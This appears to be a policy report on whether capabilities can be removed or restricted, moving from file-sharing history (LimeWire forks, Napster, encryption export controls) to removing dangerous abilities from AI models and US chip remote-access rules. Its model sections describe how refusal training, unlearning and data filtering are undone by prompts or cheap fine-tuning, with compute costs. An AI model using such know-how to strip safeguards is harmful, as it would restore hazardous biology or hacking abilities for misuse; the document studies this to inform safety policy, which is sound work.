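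By then Comcast had a different system, described in *Comcast's Protocol-Agnostic Congestion Management System* (Bastian, Klieber and colleagues, 2010). It monitored the total traffic in each part of the network. When a part came close to congestion, the system identified the customers who had recently used a disproportionate share and gave their traffic lower priority until they used less. It did not examine which programs they were running, so disguising a program would not have helped. Comcast has since retired this system too, according to the IETF, which sets internet standards.

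BitTorrent's software also changed in December 2008, when the official program began using a new method of sending data that slows down when delays grow, before it crowds out other traffic. Rossi, Testa and Valenti tested this method in *Yes, we LEDBAT*. In libtorrent's *uTP*, the developers of libtorrent, a widely used BitTorrent component, say such a method is useful because uploads could fill a modem's queue and add seconds of delay to everything else. In one test on home connections, the new method slowed down to make room for an ordinary upload, as intended, but it also slowed sharply during an ordinary download, when there was little need.

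Eckersley and colleagues had thought programmers might respond differently, by encrypting BitTorrent traffic to hide what it was, and that providers would eventually have to limit total traffic instead. Comcast did so within about a year, though probably more because of public complaints and the FCC than because of encryption.

### A court and an operator

Comcast also announced in 2008 that it would work on network congestion with BitTorrent Inc., a company founded by the protocol's inventor. Princeton CITP's *Comcast and BitTorrent* argues that such a deal would have limited effect. The company could change its own program, but many people used BitTorrent through other programs, and nobody could negotiate with the protocol itself. An update to the post concedes that BitTorrent Inc. had more influence than its author first thought, because it had bought uTorrent, one of the popular programs.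 Courts also need a person or a company to give orders to, so they face the same difficulty.

Sharing on Napster, a music service that opened in 1999, could be limited at the company's servers. The songs were on members' computers, but the servers held the index of who had which song. Record companies sued, and in 2001 a federal court ordered Napster to block copyrighted songs. The company filtered its index by name, but users got around the filter by misspelling titles. Napster took the service offline that July. Musicians who had used it to share their own work lost it too, and members could not restore Napster's index by changing the program on their computers.

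Gnutella, a later network, had no central index. Eckersley and colleagues describe how a Gnutella program keeps a list of members it has encountered before, tries them when it starts, and learns about others from those that respond. A court could still act against companies that distributed the software. In its 2005 Grokster decision, the US Supreme Court held that a company that promotes its program for copyright infringement can be liable for its users' infringement. Grokster closed that year, and a court later shut down LimeWire's service. But closing a company did not disconnect the copies of its program that users already had.

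BitTorrent was originally partly centralized. In 2003, its members found each other through a tracker, a server that kept a list of who was sharing a file. Shutting down a tracker kept newcomers from finding the members who shared the files it listed, but anyone could set up another. Later versions can also store the list across the members' own computers.

Courts are much better than software at judging purpose, because a judge can read a company's emails and ask why it built the service. Such evidence mattered a great deal in the Grokster case. But a court's order can only be as precise as the operator's control over the network. Napster could remove names from an index, but a company that had only handed out a program could do little except stop distributing it.

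### What AI networks can refuse

Today's decentralised training projects rely mostly on coordinators to limit either who can join, as in INTELLECT-1 and Orion-100B, or whose updates count, as in Covenant-72B. Covenant's participants could alter their own software, but their updates affected the model only if the validator accepted them.

The validator also partly controlled what the run was used for. It checked that participants had trained on their assigned text, which made it hard for any of them to teach the model something else. But this check did not restrict the people in charge, who chose the text. An owner who disliked their choice could only withdraw the machines, and Covenant had paid substitutes ready to replace them.

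A validator could in principle block training for a particular purpose more directly. It already tests updates on samples of text, so it could add samples on a subject such as dangerous viruses and reject any update that improved the model's score on them. This would be hard to do well, because training on ordinary biology would also improve the score, and the validator would need a supply of hazardous text. Leaving such text out of the assigned data would be simpler. Either way, the limit would last only as long as whoever ran the validator wanted it.

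Purpose is even harder to see in a network that runs trained models. Petals, released in 2022, divides the layers of a large language model among volunteers' computers. A computer in the middle of the chain receives long lists of numbers from the previous one. Its owner can decide how much to contribute but can't easily tell a student's homework question from a request for help with malware.

If a training network had no coordinator, officials could still turn to internet providers. A Covenant-72B node uploaded about 2 gigabytes every 21 minutes, or roughly 136 gigabytes a day, which would stand out on a home connection. A provider could slow that traffic down, as Comcast's second system did. But the provider could not tell from the volume alone whether the customer was training an AI model or backing up a video archive.

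## Why does removing a capability from code not stop others restoring it?

The members of a peer-to-peer network can alter the programs they run, as the builders of BitTyrant did. For the same reason, they can put back a feature that the original developers took out. The argument that deletion doesn't work has five steps:

1. Copies of the old version survive on other people's machines.
2. Whoever runs a program decides which version to run and can change it.
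3. An open-source licence gives everyone permission to change the code and pass it on.
4. The missing part is usually small, and its design is public.
5. Once one person has restored the feature, everyone else can download the result.

Code removed from almost any popular program is still available elsewhere. Most open-source projects keep every earlier version in a public archive, so people can still retrieve a feature after the developers delete it. Announcing a removal can also lead people to make more copies. When Myrient, a large archive of old video games, announced that it would close, volunteers backed up the entire collection, according to Time Extension's *This Is What AI And Greed Does* (2026).

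The last step matters most, because a single capable programmer can undo the deletion. Controls on data have the same weakness, since one leak can supply everyone. The licence matters less. It makes restoring the feature legal, but people willing to break the law don't need it, and a developer who wants to sue them has to find them first.

A limit added to a program is also easy to undo. Suppose a developer adds a check that prevents the program from connecting more than ten machines. A programmer who wants to connect an eleventh only has to find the check and delete it, which is often less work than rebuilding a missing feature.

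### LimeWire and its forks

The file-sharing program LimeWire, released in 2000, had a limit added and later lost its main functions. It was open source and used the Gnutella network, which had no central index. After the Supreme Court's Grokster decision in June 2005, the Recording Industry Association of America threatened to sue LimeWire's maker unless it stopped users from offering copyrighted songs. The company added a filter to let people share only audio files with certain licences. Some of the program's contributors responded by copying and changing the code to make an independent version, or fork, called FrostWire, which had no filter.

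Neowin's *FrostWire 4.13.1.5* dates the fork to September 2005. Other accounts say September 2004, which can hardly be right, because the Grokster decision came nine months later. Neowin also says LimeWire had put the filter into effect, while others mention only a plan. Either way, it can't have blocked much for long. In *Arista Records LLC v. Lime Group LLC*, Wood (2010) accepted a study in which the record companies' expert judged 93% of 1,800 files available through LimeWire to be copyrighted or very likely copyrighted.

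Filtering might not have worked anyway. Slater (2005) pointed out in *Lawyers, Start Your Engines!* that Napster's users flocked to unfiltered networks once it began filtering.

In May 2010 Judge Wood ruled that LimeWire's maker had induced copyright infringement. On 26 October she ordered the company to disable the program's "searching, downloading, uploading, file trading, and/or file distribution functionality", as quoted in InformationWeek's *LimeWire Ordered To Shut Down*. The order covered people who already had the program. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Arista Records LLC v. Lime Wire LLC* (2010), the company also had to offer users an uninstall tool and get the record companies' permission before releasing a new version.

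A developer normally can't switch off copies that people have already installed. LimeWire's maker told the court in July 2008 that it had no such power, and that users could carry on even if the company went out of business. *The End of Gnutella?* (Golden, 2011) explains that this changed with version 5.5.11, released on 25 July 2010. When the company announced a new version, copies of 5.5.11 or later shut down until their users installed the update. On the day of the court order, the company announced an update that didn't exist, which shut out most LimeWire users. Versions before 5.5.11 kept working.

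HITB's *RIAA Believes Current or Former Lime Wire Employee Launched Pirate Edition* (2010) reports that someone calling themselves MetaPirate released LimeWire Pirate Edition, a fork without the switch, on 8 November, 13 days after the order. Its developers had removed all dependence on LimeWire's servers, disabled remote settings and unlocked features that LimeWire had charged for. MTLR's *LimeWire Pirates* reports that the company, which denied any involvement, got a court order against MetaPirate's website, but that copies kept circulating through BitTorrent. Volunteers later continued the project under the name WireShare.

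### What happened to LimeWire's users

Restoring LimeWire took less than two weeks, but most of the people who lost it don't seem to have looked for a replacement. The NPD Group, a market research company, surveyed American internet users about file sharing. MacTech's *With LimeWire shuttered peer to peer music sharing declines* (2011) gives the survey's figures for each program, and the Recording Academy's *Music Piracy Down After LimeWire Closure* adds the overall figure for the quarter before the shutdown.

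| | July–September 2010 | October–December 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Internet users who downloaded music through file sharing | 12% | 9% |
| Share of them using LimeWire | 56% | 32% |
| Share of them using FrostWire | 10% | 21% |
| Share of them using uTorrent | 8% | 12% |

Multiplying these figures shows that LimeWire fell from about 6.7% of all internet users to 2.9%, a loss of 3.8 percentage points. FrostWire gained about 0.7 points and uTorrent 0.1, so together they offset only about a fifth of the loss. The calculation is rough because NPD rounded its figures and some people used more than one program. LimeWire also worked normally for most of October, so its real loss was probably larger.

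Press reports often cited a bigger fall, from 16% to 9%, but the 16% dates from the end of 2007. SiliconANGLE's *NPD Group Believes Shuttering LimeWire has Caused Dip in American P2P Piracy* (2011) objected that these figures don't show how much of the drop came before the shutdown. The third-quarter figure of 12% shows that file sharing had already fallen four points by then, and it fell three more around the shutdown.

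The decline may not have continued. NPD estimated 16 million users for the last quarter of 2010 and, according to The Next Web (2013), 21 million for 2012. The higher number doesn't prove a recovery, because a count for a whole year would include people whom a three-month count misses. Both estimates are well below the 2005 peak of 33 million. NPD partly credited lawsuits for the decline, and legal streaming services had also given people an easier way to get music.

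FrostWire survived, but it couldn't keep Gnutella usable. LimeWire's maker had kept a list of computers that sent spam, and its program refused to connect to them. The company's last settings file emptied that list. Anyone could copy the program for free, but Golden notes that FrostWire's developers had little revenue to pay for similar work against spam, and spammers soon overran the network, including some who wanted to disrupt music piracy. In June 2011 FrostWire announced that it would drop Gnutella and use only BitTorrent. TorrentFreak's *FrostWire 'Kills' Gnutella to Go All BitTorrent* estimated that a few million users would move with it.

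### Encryption in the 1990s

The United States government had tried something similar with encryption, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s, American law classed strong encryption software as a munition and required a licence to export it. Companies could usually sell browsers abroad only with 40-bit keys, while the American versions used 128-bit keys. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try, so the American versions had 2⁸⁸, or about 3 × 10²⁶, times as many.

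In 1998 the browser company Netscape published its source code, the version of a program that people write and read, after removing the encryption to comply with the export rules. Within days, a group based in Australia released a version with strong encryption restored. The encryption's design was public, and Australian programmers had already written a library of code that implemented it.

Others restored strong encryption without any source code. The exported version of Netscape's finished browser still contained strong encryption, because the government allowed its use with approved sites such as banks. An Australian program called Fortify switched it on for every site.

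The rules also exempted printed books. Supporters of PGP, a program for encrypting email, printed its source code and shipped the books to Europe, where volunteers scanned the pages back into a computer.

The government dropped most of these controls in January 2000. They had still made a difference, because many people abroad used whatever encryption came with their browser. In 2015, researchers found that many websites still accepted the short export keys, which attackers could by then break cheaply. The controls probably did least to hinder the foreign governments and organised criminals that worried officials most, since those groups had the best reasons to look for stronger encryption.

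### How AI has made rebuilding cheaper

The argument's fourth step assumes that the missing part is small enough to rebuild. AI has greatly increased how much one person can rebuild. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes translating the 535,496 lines of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, into the programming language Rust. Up to 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude worked at once, some writing code and others checking it for mistakes, and they finished in 11 days.

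The AI use would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner, who works for Anthropic, estimates that the job would have taken three engineers a year by hand. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* explains that such projects tended to run late because the original program kept gaining features during the rewrite, so a nine-month plan could easily take 18 months or more. The finished port had 19 known new bugs, which Bun's developers have since fixed.

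The cost is about 31 cents per line. At that rate, rebuilding a missing feature of 5,000 lines would cost around $1,500. But Sumner had the complete source code and a test suite whose more than a million checks showed the AI when it had made a mistake. Someone rebuilding a feature from a written description would have neither, and might pay far more per line.

Companies used to get some protection from keeping their source code secret and distributing only the finished program, which consists of machine instructions. Turning those instructions back into readable source code, known as decompiling, was slow. Koebler (2026), in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*, quotes Encounter, the administrator of decomp.dev, a site for hobbyists who decompile games. Encounter says that a moderately sized game used to occupy several people for years, but that recent models such as GPT-6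 Astra greatly speed up the work when a person guides them.

Decompiling suits AI because a program can check the result. In the strictest form, the rebuilt source code has to produce exactly the same machine instructions as the original, so an AI agent can keep trying until they match. Encounter announced in October 2026 that decomp.dev would close, partly because of what Encounter calls "hostile forks", in which people copy a project that volunteers have worked on for years and have an AI finish it. McClure (2026) reports in *The game reverse engineering community is the latest casualty of AI* that some decompilation communities have given up altogether.

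Some people can recreate a program without its original code. Koebler describes mostly functional AI-written clones of Adobe's creative software and Microsoft Office, as well as copies of small developers' games made without looking at the original code. Mike Nolan, who studies the politics of open-source software, told Koebler, "It's becoming so easy to recreate the functionality that you want."

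Closed code is therefore weaker protection than it was a few years ago, though it still helps. According to Encounter, many of the quick ports barely work. A company that removes a feature before release also leaves nothing to decompile, so anyone rebuilding it has to start from published descriptions or from watching what the finished product does.

### If a training project deleted its multi-site feature

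Suppose the developers of a popular open-source training program deleted the code that lets several sites train one model. Other people's copies would still have it, and so would rival programs. Research papers also explain the methods in enough detail to rebuild them. A competent programmer could write a basic version of DiLoCo, one such method, in a few hundred lines. Prime Intellect wrote its own version from Google DeepMind's paper and released it as open source in 2024.

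A large run over the internet also needs good compression, a way to handle machine failures, and checks on work from strangers. These take longer to build, but the papers on SparseLoCo and Covenant-72B describe their methods too. Deleting one project's code would probably delay a determined team by weeks or months.

Few people would give up on multi-site training because a feature had been removed from the code. LimeWire's users did give up, but millions of them were casual users who took whatever version they got. A multi-site training run starts with a small team of specialists, who are the people best able to restore the feature, and everyone who joins installs the software the team chooses. Covenant-72B's participants, for example, didn't each have to work out how to train a model over the internet.

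The deletion would also inconvenience people with ordinary reasons to link their sites, such as a university with two small clusters. A limit in the code would have the same drawback. If the program refused to continue a run past 10²⁵ FLOP, honest users would stop there, but a team that wanted to go further could delete the check. Trained models raise a separate problem because their abilities are in the weights, not in labelled lines of code that someone could delete or put back.

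### When removal works

Removing a feature works much better when the feature depends on something people can't copy along with the program, such as Napster's index. LimeWire was easier to restore because Gnutella's members could find each other without the company. If a cloud company stopped offering fast connections between its data centres, customers couldn't get them back by editing their software.

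A developer can also protect a removal with a secret key, which is used to add a digital signature to each approved version of a program. The device refuses to run anything without a valid signature, and a user who changes the code can't sign the result. Nvidia relied partly on signed software for a limiter that slowed cryptocurrency mining on its graphics cards.

However, the check has to be somewhere users can't easily change. LimeWire's settings files also carried a signature, so an outsider couldn't forge an order to shut the program down. But the program that read those files was open source, and the Pirate Edition's developers turned the remote settings off. A signature check built into a chip would be much harder to remove.

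Some features are useless unless others, such as Bitcoin's other members or Covenant-72B's validator, consent to them. A participant who restored such a feature alone would gain nothing, but a group large enough to start its own network could still use it.

A restored program can also fail more slowly because it takes too much work to maintain, as happened with FrostWire's use of Gnutella. Training software needs regular updates as chips change and developers find better methods, so a fork maintained by unpaid volunteers could soon fall behind. This is less of an obstacle for projects that pay their contributors, and AI is reducing the work of maintenance.

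Removal can also work because most people accept the default. According to Wood's ruling, LimeWire automatically offered every song a user downloaded to everyone else. Many people probably never changed this setting, so a different default could have greatly reduced the number of songs shared. Users tend to accept updates in the same way. Golden's account implies that most users had installed version 5.5.11 or later within three months of its release, although that version let the company shut them out.

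An operator that shuts a program down loses this influence. Lime Wire's *Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion for Permanent Injunction* made a version of this point in June 2010. It cited a 2007 ruling in the Grokster case against another defendant, StreamCast, which made a similar program called Morpheus. After StreamCast lost, the court refused to order an immediate end to distribution, partly because this could make it harder to move users to a filtered version later. Lime Wire had an obvious interest in the argument, but it is reasonable. People who lose a program altogether have more reason to look for a fork than people who get a slightly more limited version.

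Whether a regulator needs to make something impossible or only rarer depends on how many people it takes to do the harm. The record companies gained something from each person who stopped sharing music. Similarly, a network of home computers loses about a quarter of its computing power if a quarter of the owners leave. But a company that owns three data centres can restore the feature for itself and train at full scale even if everyone else has stopped using it.

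## Does taking a capability out of an AI model last longer?

To restore a capability that a developer has removed from a model, someone has to train the model again, which takes suitable data and some compute. A model's knowledge of viruses, for example, depends on billions of weights that also affect everything else it does, so nobody can restore it by putting back a line of code or typing in the right numbers. How much data and compute the training takes depends on how the developer removed the capability.

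Removing a capability doesn't help if the developer has already published a version that has it, because people can keep using the old copy.

### Refusing, forgetting and never learning

The usual method is refusal training, in which the developer fine-tunes a finished model on examples of dangerous requests paired with polite refusals. This changes how the model responds but leaves most of its knowledge in place. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, says safety training is often a "wrapper" around abilities the model still has.

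Researchers have also tried to make models forget specific subjects, which is called unlearning. When a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers. In one common method, the developer adjusts the weights so that text on the unwanted subject produces random-looking numbers, while other text produces nearly the same numbers as before. The model then does badly on questions about the subject, but a little further training usually brings the knowledge back.

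Data filtering removes the material before training starts, so that the model never learns it.

| Kind of removal | What the developer changes | What it took to undo in tests |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | How the model responds to certain requests | Cleverly worded prompts, or a small amount of further training |
| Forgetting | How the model processes text on the subject | At most a few hundred steps of further training |
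| Data filtering | What the model learns from | Up to thousands of steps, and a good dataset on the subject |

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) attribute the difference to the order in which a model learns. Pretraining, the initial training on a huge body of text, gives the model abilities more or less indiscriminately. Later training mostly makes those abilities easier to use, and developers have found it extremely hard to remove one.

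Refusal training is more useful when the developer keeps the weights on its own servers, because users can't retrain the model and the developer can block suspicious requests. Adding it to a finished model also takes little computing power, whereas a developer who wants to filter the training data after discovering a dangerous ability has to repeat the pretraining.

### The Deep Ignorance experiment

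O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how long the effects of filtering training data last in *Deep Ignorance*. Most of them worked at EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models, or the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one on unfiltered text and the others on text without material on biology that could help someone make a weapon.

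The filter used a list of suspicious terms that an AI model had compiled from 24,453 scientific documents. The strictest version deleted every document that contained at least two of the terms. This removed 8.4% of the documents used in most of the training and 9.4% of those in a final phase on selected text. A less strict version sent the suspicious documents in the final phase to a small AI classifier, which kept those it judged harmless. The filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

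O'Brien and colleagues tested what the models had learned with a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology related to weapons. Someone who didn't know the subject could get 46% right by always picking the longest of the four answers, compared with 25% by guessing at random. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder test in which the model never saw the options side by side.

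The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder test, but did about as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension. The best forgetting methods looked just as good at this stage, and were slightly better on the multiple-choice questions.

The methods differed much more once the researchers trained the models further on hazardous biology. Earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps. The filtered models resisted this training better than the others in nearly every test, for up to 305 million tokens, or about 9,300 steps at the batch size used (which the researchers round up to 10,000). O'Brien and colleagues describe this as more than ten times the resistance of the best alternatives.

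The experiment ended at 305 million tokens, so that figure does not measure how much further training the filtering can withstand. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) interpret the same result less favourably, as the amount of training that restores the lost performance.

Filtering also held up when the researchers fine-tuned the models on encyclopaedia articles unrelated to biology, but the forgetting methods quickly failed. A company that relied on a forgetting method could therefore undo the safeguard by accident when adapting the model to its own business.

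### What filtering leaves open

A filtered model can still use information that someone puts in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given the relevant summary with each question. Adding a forgetting method made the models much worse at using the supplied text, but no combination of safeguards withstood further training and supplied text together.

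This is less alarming if the user has to find the dangerous text first, because a person who has found it can read it without a model. A company that keeps its weights private could even make use of it by training a model without the hazardous material and giving trusted scientists a version connected to a restricted database.

Filtering seems to work for facts but not for behaviour. Other researchers found that removing insulting and hateful text sometimes made their models easier to trick into producing it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of documents, whereas a model needs no special knowledge to be rude. They also tried teaching a model false biology, expecting this to make the truth harder to restore. This training gave no clear benefit over filtering, and in many cases the filtered models' scores went up.

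The experiment used small, fairly weak models, and its questions tested factual knowledge, not whether a model could help someone through laboratory work. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) also disputes the explanation for the result, arguing that some of the apparent resistance may come from how the weights happen to be arranged rather than from the missing information.

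### Newer tests

Rathi and Radford filtered text more finely, removing individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. Even short passages can teach a model something, as when GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some French from phrases quoted in English web pages. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a safe stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute, compared with about 1/30 when they removed whole documents.

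Both kinds of filtering had a bigger effect on bigger models. But when the researchers retrained their largest models on medical text, the effect of filtering whole documents lasted only 1.5 times as long as that of a leading forgetting method, while the effect of removing individual words and phrases lasted 13 times as long. *Deep Ignorance* found a tenfold advantage for filtering whole documents. The difference may be that medicine is harder to filter because it comes up in so many ordinary documents.

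Finer filtering also made the model easier to control. After refusal training, it refused medical questions about twice as often as the model trained on unfiltered data, and it still answered other questions normally. The model trained on data filtered by whole documents refused harmless questions almost as often as medical ones.

Fine-tuning Evo 2 on the viruses filtered out of its training data had already improved it, but nobody knew how well it would have done without the filtering. Maiwald and colleagues compared filtered and unfiltered models directly, using protein models, which learn by guessing hidden parts of a protein's sequence. They trained both versions at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters.

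Leaving out viral proteins made the larger models clearly worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viruses but barely changed their results for other proteins. More than three-quarters of the drop in performance on the basic guessing task came from one family, the retroviruses, so an average across all viruses is a misleading measure of how well the filter covers any particular one.

Further training on the removed sequences restored almost all of the lost capability. For the largest model, this took 1.4 × 10¹⁹ to 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than half a percent of the compute used for pretraining, and would cost $47 to $79 in rented H100 time.

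The computation needed to restore the guessing ability rose steeply with model size, but perhaps mainly because each token takes more computation in a bigger model. By the 6ND formula, the model with 650 million parameters needed about 1.1 billion tokens and the one with 3 billion needed between 0.8 and 1.3 billion. The steep rise therefore may not mean that filtering will protect the biggest models well. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less further training as a share of their pretraining, so it is unclear whether larger size helps the developer or the person undoing the filter.

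A filter always misses some material, and *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) argues that larger models need more accurate filters because a fixed number of missed examples can be enough to influence them. It proposes steering what a model learns about a subject into a small set of weights that the developer can later delete. In a test on a 64-million-parameter model, with up to 40% of the unwanted text unlabelled, the model retained only as much after the deletion as it would have learned from less than 2% of that text. A developer could also keep both versions and offer the complete one only to trusted users.

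*DETER* (2026) instead trains the model against the unwanted subject during pretraining. It also used medicine as a stand-in, with models of up to about a billion parameters, and it suggests that filtering may still become more important as models grow. Nobody has shown that either method works on a model near the frontier.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI tried removing a dangerous ability from *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, one of the most capable open-weight models. The model's page lists 2.8 trillion parameters, about 400 times as many as the *Deep Ignorance* models have.

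Moonshot noticed that its models got steadily better at hacking as it trained them further. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company traced this to security material in its general data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks. It also trained a version with both left in to measure the difference.

The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the core of the Linux operating system. For each flaw, the model had three attempts to build a working attack. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results:

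| Model | Share of hacking tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But it eliminated fewer than 10 of the 57 points the model would otherwise have gained over K3. About five-sixths of the improvement came from training that Moonshot considered general.

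This is a weaker form of filtering than the one in *Deep Ignorance*. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a further-trained version of K3, so the company did not repeat the pretraining, and the new model started with whatever K3 had already learned about hacking. Filtering from the start of pretraining might have removed more of that knowledge.

Filtering probably wouldn't have removed most of the hacking ability, though, because hacking depends heavily on skills that a good programmer needs anyway. Finding a flaw means reading code closely and noticing where it does something the programmer didn't intend. A model can often work this out from the code itself, then run an attack to see whether it succeeds, but it can't work out how a particular virus behaves in animals without the measurements. Moonshot's test also gave the model the program's source code and a short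 hint, so it had much of the information it needed, like the filtered biology models that could read the summaries.

AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that Moonshot said it wanted to avoid releasing open weights that advanced the overall frontier of hacking ability. This was a modest aim, because a dangerous model could meet it if some closed model was better at hacking.

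Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, and AISI then tested the model on simulated company networks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares it with a model that Anthropic had released in June under restricted access. Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026) reports that, on one small network, Kimi completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. Ten attempts are too few to say which is better. Neither model got through the hardest network, though two newer OpenAI models had. None of the networks had people defending them.

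Kimi refused none of the tasks, so AISI didn't have to modify the model or trick it into cooperating. Each successful attack cost about $42 to run. Someone who wanted to use the model for hacking would therefore have little reason to restore what Moonshot took out.

### What restoring a capability costs

For the *Deep Ignorance* models, the 6ND formula gives the compute used in the further training:

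6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (305 × 10⁶) ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed would do this in about nine hours. Maiwald and colleagues estimate the price at about $50 for someone who already has a suitable dataset and knows how to fine-tune a model.

| | Compute (FLOP) | Compared with the further training |
|---|---|---|
| Further training in *Deep Ignorance* | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ | 1 |
| Original training of the same model | 2.3 × 10²² | 1,800 times as much |
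| A proposed limit on fine-tuning | 10²³ | 7,900 times as much |
| The EU's threshold for the most advanced models | 10²⁵ | 790,000 times as much |

Larger models take more computing power to retrain, but retraining one on the same amount of data would still fall below the proposed limit. Even if Kimi K3.1 Pro used all 2.8 trillion parameters for every token, training it on 305 million tokens would take 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, a twentieth of the limit. The real figure would be much lower if the model, like K3, uses only some of its parameters for each token. But anyone retraining it would need enough chips to hold the model, which rules out most hobbyists.

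A regulator could lower the limit to 10¹⁹ FLOP, but the limit would then cover anyone who rented one chip for a working day. Hospitals, universities and small companies fine-tune models at this scale for ordinary reasons, and a regulator can't tell from the compute total what the training data is about.

Data is likely to be the bigger obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can do 100 steps of training can almost certainly do several thousand more. Collecting good material is harder. The dataset and questions they used cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material could require expertise that few people have. Filtering therefore works best alongside restrictions on access to the data. Maiwald and colleagues could restore their models so cheaply partly because the viral sequences were already public.

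Compute limits can still restrain people who want to train a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro from scratch, but not those who only want to make small changes to the published weights.

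## What does the law say about renting and linking computers?

Training a large model from scratch takes thousands of chips, which the developer can own or rent. American export law restricted the sale of AI chips years before it restricted renting them. Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not legally buy an advanced Nvidia chip could usually use one over the internet, as long as someone else owned it and kept it outside China.

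### Why renting was not exporting

The gap goes back to January 2009, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, said in an advisory opinion that supplying computing capacity through a grid or a cloud was not subject to its rules. An export happens when goods, software or technical information go abroad, and a cloud customer receives only the results of a calculation. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that BIS similarly let foreigners use a program on an American server if they couldn't download it or get its code. BIS reaffirmed the 2009 position in 2014.

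The opinion mattered much more once the United States began restricting chip sales to China in 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) later required a licence for sales to Chinese-owned companies in other countries too, and in guidance of 31 May it told exporters to keep applying for these licences (BIS, 2026). A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary therefore needed a licence to buy H100s, but it could rent the same chips from a Malaysian company without one.

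President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set reporting rules for single models and also required companies to report the location and total computing power of any very large cluster. A cluster counted if its machines were in one data centre, were connected at more than 100 gigabits per second, and could together do 10²⁰ operations per second, which takes about 100,000 H100s at their 16-bit rate. Two linked data centres with 60,000 H100s each would not have counted, because each fell below the threshold on its own.

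The order also required the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have had to check their customers' identities. The department proposed rules in January 2024 but had not finished them when President Trump revoked the order a year later.

In its last days, the Biden administration also issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with different terms for different groups of countries. Companies and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 BIS announced it would not enforce the rule.

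For a while, BIS dealt with remote access mainly through conditions on individual sales. For example, a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register set terms for licences to sell certain chips to China. Buyers had to check their own customers and prevent unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

### The rule of November 2026

The current rule took effect on 19 November 2026, and the public can comment on it until 19 January 2027. It is an "interim final rule", which lets the department bypass much of the usual process, according to Johnson (2026) in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*.

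In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS leaves the 2009 opinion partly in place. It still doesn't treat renting out a computer as an export. Instead, it restricts the supply of chips to data centres that rent them to certain customers. A company needs a licence to export a chip, re-export it or transfer it within a foreign country if four conditions hold:

1. The item is an advanced AI chip, or equipment containing one, that export controls already cover.
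2. It is for a data centre, in any country, that will give computing power to a company based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.
3. The computing power exceeds 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), a measure of chip speed.
4. The company making the transfer has "knowledge" of this use.

BIS decides applications case by case. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers, because it considers them a smaller threat.

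A customer's nationality depends on its headquarters and its ultimate parent company. A Singaporean start-up counts as Chinese if it belongs to a Cayman Islands holding company with a Chinese parent. The rule also covers "indirect" access and computing done "for" a Chinese company, so an independent Singaporean firm can't rent the chips and then let a Chinese company use them.

In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer that awareness if a company deliberately avoided finding out. Suppose a chip maker sells to a server maker, which sells to a Malaysian data centre, which rents to a reseller with a Chinese customer. The chip maker may honestly not know who the customer is. But the data centre would have a poor defence if it rented 2,000 chips to the reseller without ever asking who would use them.

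Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's guide, explains that owners also need a licence before switching chips they already own from a permitted use to one above the threshold, even if they took no part in the original export. Data centres that were already serving customers with such uses have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, or they "face future export restrictions".

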